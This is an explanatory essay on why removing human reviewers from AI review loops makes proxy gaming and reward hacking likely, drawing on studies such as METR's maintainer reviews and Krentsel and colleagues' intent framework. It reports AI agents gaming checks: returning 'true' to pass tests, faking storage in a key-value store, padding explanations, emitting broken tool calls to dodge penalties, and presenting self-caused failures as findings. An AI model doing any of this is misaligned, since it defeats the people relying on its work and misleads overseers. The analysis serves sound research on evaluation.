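# Human Checkpoints and Automated Quality Signals: When Removing People from Review Makes Proxy Gaming Likely

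## The review loop: producers, evaluators and stand-ins for intent

In a review loop, a producer makes a piece of work, an evaluator accepts, rejects or scores it, and the result shapes what the producer makes next or what goes out to users. When AI systems do the work, the producer is a language model, often running as an agent that edits files and runs commands over many steps without a person directing each one. The evaluator may be a person who reads the work, or it may be a program, such as a suite of tests, a second language model that grades the first, or a tally of users' thumbs-up clicks. An automated signal is a verdict or score produced without a person judging the item.

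Review is moving from people to programs in large part because there is so much work to check. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, still reads and reviews code but finds that agents write more than anyone can read, so the software around the agent has to do more of the checking. But work can score well on an automated signal in ways that defeat the work's purpose. This is proxy gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking when a trained model does it.

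### One small loop

Suppose a company wants a function that checks whether text entered in a sign-up form is a plausible email address before the form stores it. A developer describes the function in a sentence and adds four tests, each of which passes if the function returns "true" for a genuine address. The producer, an agent, writes a first version that uses a pattern-matching rule. The evaluator, the test suite, runs it, and the test for an address with a plus sign fails. The agent receives the error message and writes a second version, a single line that returns "true" for any input, and all four tests pass.

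The next step is selection, which applies a rule to the verdicts to determine what happens to each version. Here the rule is to keep the first version that passes every check, so the one-liner is kept and the sign-up form starts accepting "asdf" as an email address.

A human checkpoint is a point in the loop where a person examines the work itself and can stop it or change the criteria. With one in place before release, this particular shortcut would probably not last ten seconds, because anyone who opens the file can see that the function checks nothing. The reviewer can also add tests that feed in malformed addresses, and then the next round runs against better criteria. (An agent could answer that by rejecting exactly those strings and accepting everything else, so one repair may not be enough.)

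The sign-up form was a made-up example, but coding agents have taken the same shortcut in practice. In July 2025, the software company StrongDM set up a team to build software without anyone writing code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the team made little progress until it added tests, and that the agent then soon began taking shortcuts, including "return true", which McCarthy calls "a great way to pass narrowly written tests". The same idea appears in the working notes that some models write before they answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces notes that OpenAI's models wrote during training, including one that reads, "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

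### Where the loops run

During training, the evaluator's verdict changes the producer itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works in reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. If the one-line validator earns full marks, the update makes that kind of answer more likely, even if nobody intends this and the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

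A second review loop determines whether a finished model is released. OpenAI says it puts a candidate for release in ChatGPT through offline evaluations, safety tests and A/B tests. The offline evaluations are fixed sets of questions that the company treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is", and in the A/B tests a small group of users tries the new version. Experienced staff also talk to the model and form a view of how it behaves, which the company informally calls a vibe check. Those conversations are a human checkpoint if the staff can stop the release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update on the strength of good test results despite testers' doubts, and rolled it back within days.

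In production work, the verdict decides whether a change is merged into the shared code that customers run. StrongDM's rules for its team include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team instead tests code against what it calls scenarios, which are stories of a user completing a task from start to finish. These are often stored outside the codebase so that the agent cannot quietly rewrite them to match its code. A language model helps judge the results, and the team measures success by the share of observed runs that would likely satisfy the user. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that such a system still pushes agents to score well on a stand-in for user satisfaction, and that subtler versions of "return true", code that passes a test without doing the work, will be harder to catch.

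A mistaken acceptance in production puts one bad change into one product, where somebody can later find and remove it. The same mistake during training becomes part of how the model behaves on every later task.

### Intent and its stand-ins

The validator went wrong because what the tests measured differed from what the developer wanted. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines intent as what the responsible people want the deployed behaviour to be, and adds that intent has no authoritative written form. A requirement is the part of that intent somebody has written down, so it is incomplete.

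Krentsel and colleagues use as their running example an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values it received. The benchmark generated its values predictably, so the program kept only the seed, the starting number from which it could recompute them all. Krentsel and colleagues say their requirements never stated that a store must keep whatever clients send, which few people would think to write down. The test data were also more regular than anything real clients would supply.

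A proxy is a measurable stand-in for intent. Rogero lists familiar examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. Sometimes a proxy matches the intent exactly. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so if only the correct sum matters, testing every pair leaves nothing to game. Krentsel and colleagues point out that this holds only for the sum. Power consumption or behaviour under faults would need separate requirements, each with its own omissions.

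A false acceptance occurs when an evaluator passes work that violates the intent, whether through gaming or plain error. Suppose two programs have the same race condition, a bug that shows up only when two operations happen to overlap. In the first program, the bug was accidental and the tests missed it. In the second, the agent removed the locks that prevent such overlaps because the program ran faster without them, and the tests included no workload that would expose the problem. Both are false acceptances, but Krentsel and colleagues call only the second reward hacking, because the loop selected that program for the behaviour that violates the intent.

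That difference helps predict what a loop will do. Accidental bugs appear roughly as often as the producer makes mistakes, while defects that raise the score become more common as optimisation pressure increases, meaning as the loop searches harder for high scores.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in borderline cases. Suppose the written request plainly asked for malformed addresses to fail, but the tests never tried one. Krentsel and colleagues would call the one-line validator an "evaluation gap", a hole in the testing that more thorough tests or a formal proof can close, rather than reward hacking. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) uses "reward hacking" more broadly in *The Verification Horizon*, for output that passes the tests without genuinely solving the task. The broader definition is better for comparing evaluators, because a reviewer who opens the file would catch the shortcut whichever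 gap let it through.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People gamed measures long before language models existed. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, after central banks had targeted the measures of the money supply that best tracked inflation and the relationship had broken down. His own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's restatement from 1997.

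Campbell's law, from the American social scientist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's cases, which resembles the email validator, a schooling programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to test items.

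Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's version arguably came first. Campbell had in mind people who know about the measure and try to influence it, while Goodhart's wording does not require deliberate manipulation. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, the simplest of which requires only selection on an imperfect score. Both versions apply to AI review loops, where a search can find a high-scoring shortcut by chance and some models also reason openly about how to fool the check.

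### What a good signal would need

The Qwen Team proposes three requirements that can be used to compare automated signals as proxies for intent. A signal is scalable if it is practical to produce in the quantities that training needs. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects the real intent. It is robust if it stays faithful on varied and hostile inputs, and under pressure from a producer that keeps getting better.

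The team claims that most existing approaches meet only two of three requirements, which are scalability, faithfulness to intent, and robustness to exploitation. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Model judges also scale well and can capture much more of the intent, but a producer learns to exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert human review is faithful and robust, but there is never enough of it.

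This framing is useful but rough, and the team does not measure the three properties side by side. "Robust" overstates the reliability of tests, since more than a quarter of attempts on coding benchmarks in the team's own experiments passed by using a shortcut until the team began monitoring for them. The properties are also hard to separate. A test suite that covers little of the intent can be robust only for the part it covers, and the email validator passed its tests without attacking them. The framing also assumes that expert reviewers are attentive, informed and free to reject the work.

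If the map is even roughly right, a team that replaces a human reviewer with a test suite loses coverage of intent, and a team that uses a model judge instead loses resistance to pressure.

### One person at the item, or thousands in bulk

Thumbs-up ratings collected in bulk work as an automated signal, even though a person gives each one. Nobody asked that person whether the work met anyone's intent, and the click cannot stop a release or change the criteria. Before it has any effect, a program combines it with many others, and the selection step receives a number. The ratings can also be systematically biased. OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, and a training process can learn to exploit that bias as readily as a gap in a test suite.

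The same applies when a developer trains a reward model on people's ratings of individual answers. The reward model then scores new answers without a person checking them.

A reasonable counterargument comes from Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, which describes how the company, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on the behaviour of live users. Cursor argues that people trying to get something done are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. That seems right as far as it goes, but the company's first example is a hack that had little to do with users' judgement. It exploited a flaw in how the pipeline turned users' behaviour into a score. The pipeline discarded any example containing an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), and Composer learned to emit broken calls on purpose.

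In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers but warns against compressing their feedback into a reward model, which it expects a stronger producer to exploit. Its alternative uses 125,528 working sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. A language model labels the user's attitude in each round as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral and 3.5% positive. So a model judge interprets the engineers' replies before they become a training signal, and in most rounds it finds no clear verdict. An engineer who reads a change and refuses it is acting as a human checkpoint, but when the same engineer types "no, revert it" in one of these sessions, the reply becomes one of half a million labelled rounds in an automated signal.

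### The question as an experiment

A team that drops human review will often change its model, tools and volume of work in the same months, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of what dropping review did. A fair test compares two arms with the same tasks, the same starting model and the same search, meaning the same number of attempts per task or the same training method for the same number of steps. A person examines the work in only one arm. Afterwards, somebody counts the false acceptances in each arm, using a standard that neither arm used for selection.

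Removing the human reviewer could raise that count in two ways. First, faults the reviewer would have caught now pass, and this is visible after a single round. Second, shortcuts that used to be rejected are now rewarded, so a producer that learns from verdicts will take more of them. A short trial would miss this second effect, because it appears only after the loop has run for a while.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, ran an experiment of this kind using only automated evaluators. A small language model learned to explain why an access-control rule allows or blocks an action. The rules cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to compute exactly which facts decide each case, so the true quality of every explanation could be measured throughout. Every run started from the same model and lasted 150 training steps, and only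 the evaluator changed. With the exact evaluator, true quality on unseen rules rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Another evaluator checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize unnecessary ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three decided the outcome. Its score from this evaluator reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667.

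Other flawed evaluators in the same experiment, including a model judge, did no harm because they still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. The padding evaluator did damage in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven. The amount of damage varied, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why. Whether an imperfect automated signal leads to gaming depends largely on which errors it makes and whether the producer's outputs can trigger them.

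None of these runs included a human reviewer. A test of review loops would use the same producer and search, first with a human reviewer and then without one, and compare the number of false acceptances.

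## Why a human reviewer can judge intent and not only the metric

The case for expecting fewer false acceptances with a human reviewer doesn't assume that people are more careful than programs, which they often aren't. It rests on where the standard for acceptable work comes from. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Part of what people want from a piece of work is tacit: they hold it without having put it into words.
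2. People recognise a violation of what they want more readily than they can state the rule it breaks.
3. People revise their criteria when a result surprises them.
4. Only some people have the authority to decide what counts as acceptable.
5. So a person who examines the work can reject it for reasons that no written requirement or test contains, and can then add those reasons to the criteria.

Krentsel and colleagues rest their case for human judgement on much the same premises.

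### How well the premises hold up

In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that the project turned out to need. In their example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again" but does not mention that the shop must charge each order only once. In this case, a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so following the instruction literally would charge customers twice.

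The same analysis also weakens the premise, because an agent could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. In the checkout case, the completed payments are already in the request logs, so an evaluator that read them could catch the double charge without asking anyone. Current models are bad at inferring missing requirements. On a benchmark of this skill, the success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with a partial instruction than with a full specification, even though the project files and test runs contained enough to work out what was missing. In that benchmark, another model played the user in place of real customers. The weakness may shrink as models improve, but other parts of intent are not in any file. The Qwen Team notes in *The Verification Horizon* that the purpose of a code change may depend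 on offline discussions and on what the project's maintainers expect.

Some of the best evidence that people judge cases better than they write rules comes from TiCoder, a tool described in *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026). TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the developer whether an output is right. Someone who asks for the shared elements of two lists may never have thought about duplicates. But the same person can say "no" at once when shown that [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] would give [2,2], and the tool then discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, correct evaluation of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and the tool chose which cases the developers judged.

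People are worse at judging abstract rules. Lahiri describes a formal specification for the same sort of task, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the output to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, a flaw the reviewers missed and an automated check found. A reviewer who sees only a specification or a summary instead of the behaviour probably loses much of the advantage the argument relies on.

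There is also direct evidence that reviewers change their criteria during review. In the user study in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners devised checks for a model that picked out well-known people and other entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new types of bad output. Two first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then relaxed this to "most" after seeing how much the outputs varied. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers call this criteria drift.

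It is less clear whether drift brings the criteria closer to what people want. The two who settled for "most" may have discovered their real standard, or a mediocre model may have led them to lower it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar drift and leaves open how much of it is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. Krentsel and colleagues give a more persuasive example, in which a business owner does not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure one. The new rule responds to a consequence the owner cares about, money leaving the business.

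Authority is a different kind of premise because experiments on accuracy can't confirm it. A strict latency target may conflict with a rule to encrypt every request, and "prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to the networking team and another to the billing team. More facts about the software won't settle which requirement or reading should win, so someone responsible for the product has to choose. But authority doesn't help anyone spot a fault, and a contractor without it may notice what is wrong with a change that a manager with full authority would approve. The premise also rules out many human reviewers as sources of intent, because a reviewer who has to guess what the product's owner wants is relying on a proxy too.

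### Two gaps that lie outside the loop

Krentsel and colleagues turn this into a framework with a few letters. *I* is intent, and *R* is the set of recorded requirements. *W* is the real world in which the software will run. *M* is the environment model, meaning the assumptions about inputs, workloads, hardware and failures under which the testing takes place (it has nothing to do with language models). The evaluator, *E*, checks an implementation *P*, and the agent keeps revising *P* until

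E(P, R, M) = pass.

At best, a pass establishes that a piece of work *P* satisfies the stated requirement *R* under the evaluator's model of the world *M*. People need to know whether *P* satisfies their intent *I* in the actual world *W*. The difference between *R* and *I* is the requirement gap, and the difference between *M* and *W* is the model gap. Better testing, or even a formal proof, can make the evaluator's verdict completely reliable without narrowing either gap, because both gaps come from the requirement and model the evaluator was given.

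The key-value store that did not store its values is an example of both gaps. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) report this case from their own laboratory in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. Their automated pipeline had gone through about 12 rounds without progress when throughput rose roughly sixfold. The agent had exploited the fact that the benchmark computed each test value from its key and a small seed. Its program kept 16 bytes per key and recalculated the rest, so the entire workload fitted in memory and ran faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, opened the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads.

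The missing rule about keeping clients' data is the requirement gap, and the predictable test values are the model gap. Fixing one does not fix the other. If the team adds the missing rule to *R* but keeps the old benchmark, the tests still don't distinguish storing values from recalculating them. Randomising the values defeats this trick, but the rule it broke is still missing from the requirements.

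The reviewer had a sense of how large a speed-up is plausible and knew that a store is for storing things, neither of which was in *R* or *M*. The reviewer was also lucky that the jump was sixfold, which is hard to ignore. The same trick with a 10% gain might well have passed review. To fix this, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues recommend hidden randomness in each run, plus tests that restart the system and force it to produce what it stored. These checks illustrate the last step of the argument, in which a person's rejection becomes a criterion that a program can apply from then on.

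### What more automated reviewers add

A team could instead have given the store to five model reviewers, each with the same requirements, benchmark and test results. Krentsel and colleagues argue that such reviewers examine *P* more thoroughly but supply no new evidence that *R* captures *I* or that *M* represents *W*. They may find ordinary bugs that the first evaluator missed. But if nobody wrote down that the store must keep its clients' data, all five are working from requirements that omit it.

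Model reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence bears on another, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.391, that comes to 2.18 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. If φ stayed the same, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The models are no longer current and the task wasn't code review, so the exact figure may not carry over, but a team that counts five approvals as five separate opinions is very likely overcounting.

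A model reviewer can apply some of a trade's general common sense, so "no new evidence" is too strong if it covers what the model already knows. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues added an auditor agent to their pipeline to check the code for violations of unstated assumptions. In one run, it found that the program had dropped its hash function and was using each key directly as a position in an array, which worked only because the keys in that dataset were closely packed whole numbers. The auditor then wrote a test that scrambled the keys, and the shortcut failed. It was presumably drawing on what language models learn in training about how databases normally work. But a model reviewer can't know what a particular company wants unless it gets that information somehow.

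Automation can also collect new facts. *AIChilles* (2026) describes searching valid workloads for cases where an AI-evolved program has weaknesses that the human-written original lacks. Such a search can narrow the model gap in a way that rereading the same files cannot, although somebody still has to decide which workloads count as valid.

### The same argument about pay

Economists studied this problem in employment long before coding agents existed. The theory of incomplete contracts starts from the observation that no contract can cover every situation that might matter. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, asked what an employer should do when the only measure a court could enforce is distorted.

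In a 1993 working paper, Baker and colleagues describe division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady earnings growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance. At Sears, mechanics whose pay depended on repair profits misled customers into unnecessary repairs. The welding manufacturer Lincoln Electric also paid for measured output, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' views of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

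In their model, a worker chooses an effort level *a*, which is the probability of making a valuable contribution. The firm can see that contribution but could not prove it to a court. It can prove a measured result, which occurs with probability μ*a*. The factor μ averages 1 but varies from day to day, and the worker knows its value before deciding how hard to work. When μ is near zero, effort creates value that the measure misses. When μ is far above 1, a little effort moves the measure but creates almost no value, as with an agent that has found "return true".

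If the firm can pay only for the measured result, the best bonus is 1/(1 + Var(μ)), where 1 is the bonus a perfect measure would deserve. With a variance of 1, the firm should pay half. Now suppose the firm also pays a bonus *b* for the contribution that its managers see. The best bonus for the measured result becomes

(1 − b) / (1 + Var(μ)).

With *b* at 0.6, the weight on the metric falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A firm that can base more of its rewards on judgement needs to put less weight on the number that people can game.

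Judgement and measurement can also support each other. No court enforces the subjective bonus, so the firm is always tempted to claim that the work was poor and keep the money. The firm pays the bonus only while the future relationship is worth more than the bonus. If the job would not be worth offering with the measured bonus alone, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger subjective bonus. But if the job would be worth offering with the measured bonus alone, improving the measure has the opposite effect. A good enough measure then makes subjective bonuses impossible to sustain, even if they would have produced the ideal result.

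In its basic version, the model assumes that managers see the worker's true contribution, so it shows the value of judgement that tracks intent but not whether real judgement does so. The worker also has to trust the employer to pay, which does not apply to a language model. The employer's temptation not to pay has a closer parallel in review loops, where a company that could ship on test scores alone has a reason to overrule a reviewer whose objection would delay the release.

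### Predicting the reviewer, or asking first

A company with thousands of past verdicts from its reviewers could train a model to predict the next one. Krentsel and colleagues reply that many different predictors could match every recorded verdict and still disagree on cases nobody has judged. They are right, but the same problem applies to a new employee who learns the job from past decisions. Their standard requires someone to certify that the requirement gap has closed, which human reviewers can't do either. For routine changes that closely resemble earlier ones, a good predictor might make fewer mistakes than a busy reviewer.

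The predictor is weakest on unusual work, where the argument for human review is strongest. Optimisation pressure pushes a producer towards such work, and past verdicts are a poor guide to it. A predictor also keeps applying old criteria after their owner has changed them. If the business owner starts to require approval for large refunds, a model trained on last year's decisions will keep letting them through until somebody retrains it. The owner can delegate decisions to the predictor but remains answerable for what it approves. Krentsel and colleagues accept such delegation for routine, bounded decisions.

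A second objection is that human reviewers often see no more than the model reviewers do. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that a person who relies on the same requirements and test results may inherit the same blind spots. Some faults are also almost impossible to find by reading code. One bug in the store returned half-written data in 3 of 675 million reads. Ten automated audits of the code missed it, and a human reader probably would have too, but a test that checked the returned values at scale caught it. A reviewer is better able to judge intent with access to things outside the loop, such as the running product, its users and the history of the business, and with the power to refuse. A person who receives a requirements document and a list of passing tests has hardly any of that, and fatigue or haste can weaken the review further.

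Agents could also ask what people want before they start, and there is good evidence that this helps. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small model trained to ask clarifying questions about software tasks reached 88% of the performance achieved with full specifications. It matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, though the user was simulated. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 100% of the original tasks in one benchmark. When information was removed from the tasks, that fell to 47%, but it rose to 78% when the model could ask questions. On a different benchmark of coding tasks, GPT-5.2 recovered its full performance when it could ask questions.

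An agent has to notice that something is missing, which is difficult. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, finds that when frontier models must decide for themselves whether to ask, none recovers more than a fraction of the performance it achieves with full information, although training improves this. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated.

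Unstated prohibitions are the hardest case. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 20 combinations of models and agent software on tasks with parts of the instructions made vague or removed. When the missing part was a constraint, such as which files the agent must not open, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73. An agent that can see how to finish a task has little reason to ask whether anything is forbidden. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would get much of the unfinished work done but leave most of these violations in place.

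Even a system that asked perfect questions would need a person to answer them, so asking moves human judgement earlier in the loop but doesn't remove it. Asking early also misses preferences that people form only when they see the result.

### Where a signal can capture the intent

The argument for human review weakens as intent and environment become easier to write down completely. For the 8-bit adder whose users want only the correct sum, *R* is the formula (x + y) mod 256, *M* is the full list of input pairs under fixed rules of logic, and both gaps close. Speeding up an existing program is an intermediate case. The old version contains many decisions that nobody wrote down, so "behave as before" specifies much more than a fresh description would. But it still covers only the behaviour that somebody compares. Krentsel and colleagues point out that if no test stores a 4 MB value, nobody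 knows what happens to one.

Computer-checked mathematics comes closest to the adder while dealing with problems that matter. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found by the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the communities certified it as correct the next day. Nobody had to read all those lines to know that the theorem is true. With a proof of this kind, people only need to check that the formal statement and the definitions it relies on match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

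Krentsel and colleagues explain that this works because the formal system is the relevant world when the task is checking a proof, so the model gap effectively disappears. A requirement gap remains, because someone may translate an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement, and a checker will then certify a proof of that statement. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have had since 1859 to agree on what it says. A new payment system has no such statement, and the experts who approved a specification that an empty list satisfies had only two lines to check. Even in mathematics, Lean's verdict matches what people want only when they want to know whether the theorem is true. It doesn't measure whether they can understand the proof and learn from it.

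## How often people reject work that automated checks accept

The share of work that people reject after it passes an automated check is a rough measure of what the check leaves out. Software is well suited to this comparison because open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which changes go into the shared code, and many past changes come with their own tests.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a detailed comparison of this kind in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed. The model then writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and the grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen.

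METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had previously merged. METR did not tell them which patches were AI-written, though they could have guessed from the style of the code or remembered an old patch. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, but without the projects' usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

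### A baseline of 68%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or about 32 of the 47. Some of this is probably taste, because on average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable. It would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that a third of merged human work fails, so METR divides the maintainers' acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

adjusted acceptance = share accepted / 0.68

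If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the problems, the adjusted figure is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passed the tests.

After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that the models' solutions passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers accepted them on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject about two-fifths of the solutions that passed the tests. METR puts the share at roughly half.

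The adjustment is the least certain part of the result. A sample of 47 patches is compatible with a true baseline anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to about 16 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 81%. METR also tried a softer standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

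The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Pytest had only one maintainer in the study, so it's impossible to tell how much of its larger gap comes from the project and how much from that maintainer.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the reported problem but broke other code, and some passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. These functional failures are more worrying than untidy code because tests are supposed to check that code works.

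The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests were faulted only for poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models by this measure.

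It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainers' acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls these results weak evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly, which seems right.

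METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates involve some extrapolation because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but METR is confident that the test-based figure is much too high.

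Each model had one attempt at each patch and could not respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models could not meet the maintainers' standard, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24 points come from models that are now well behind the frontier.

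The study followed a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches and found none that a project could merge without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring each of these four up to standard, about a third of the time human developers had spent on such tasks from scratch.

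Four patches are too few to support a percentage, and both projects have very high standards. The tasks were also much larger than those in the 2026 study: human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17. The 2026 study improved on the earlier design by using real maintainers and adding a human baseline.

### Tests that reject good work

METR's main comparison assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR showed maintainers some failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where a valid patch had failed the tests.

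*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports far more flaws in the same benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

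OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are likely to be concentrated, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. Still, the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's result of one in 27 doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because a test may be able to reject valid work even if every failing patch in a small sample was bad. If METR did miss many valid patches, the true gap is smaller than 24 points, but the maintainers' verdicts on the patches that passed would not change.

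Overly strict tests also make high scores misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that its information about the parameter came from the project's later release notes. An equally good engineer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed.

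OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after a second audit, which found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This time, some tests were too strict, and others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault that human engineers chose most often was thin coverage. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%. People may be better at noticing what a test leaves out, although the engineers were also more likely to call a task broken in general.

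### Newer models and stricter grading

Models have improved greatly since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but people still reject much of their work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 of these tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted the same work.

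In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a write-up would have accepted the work.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on newer models in November. Epoch tested six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

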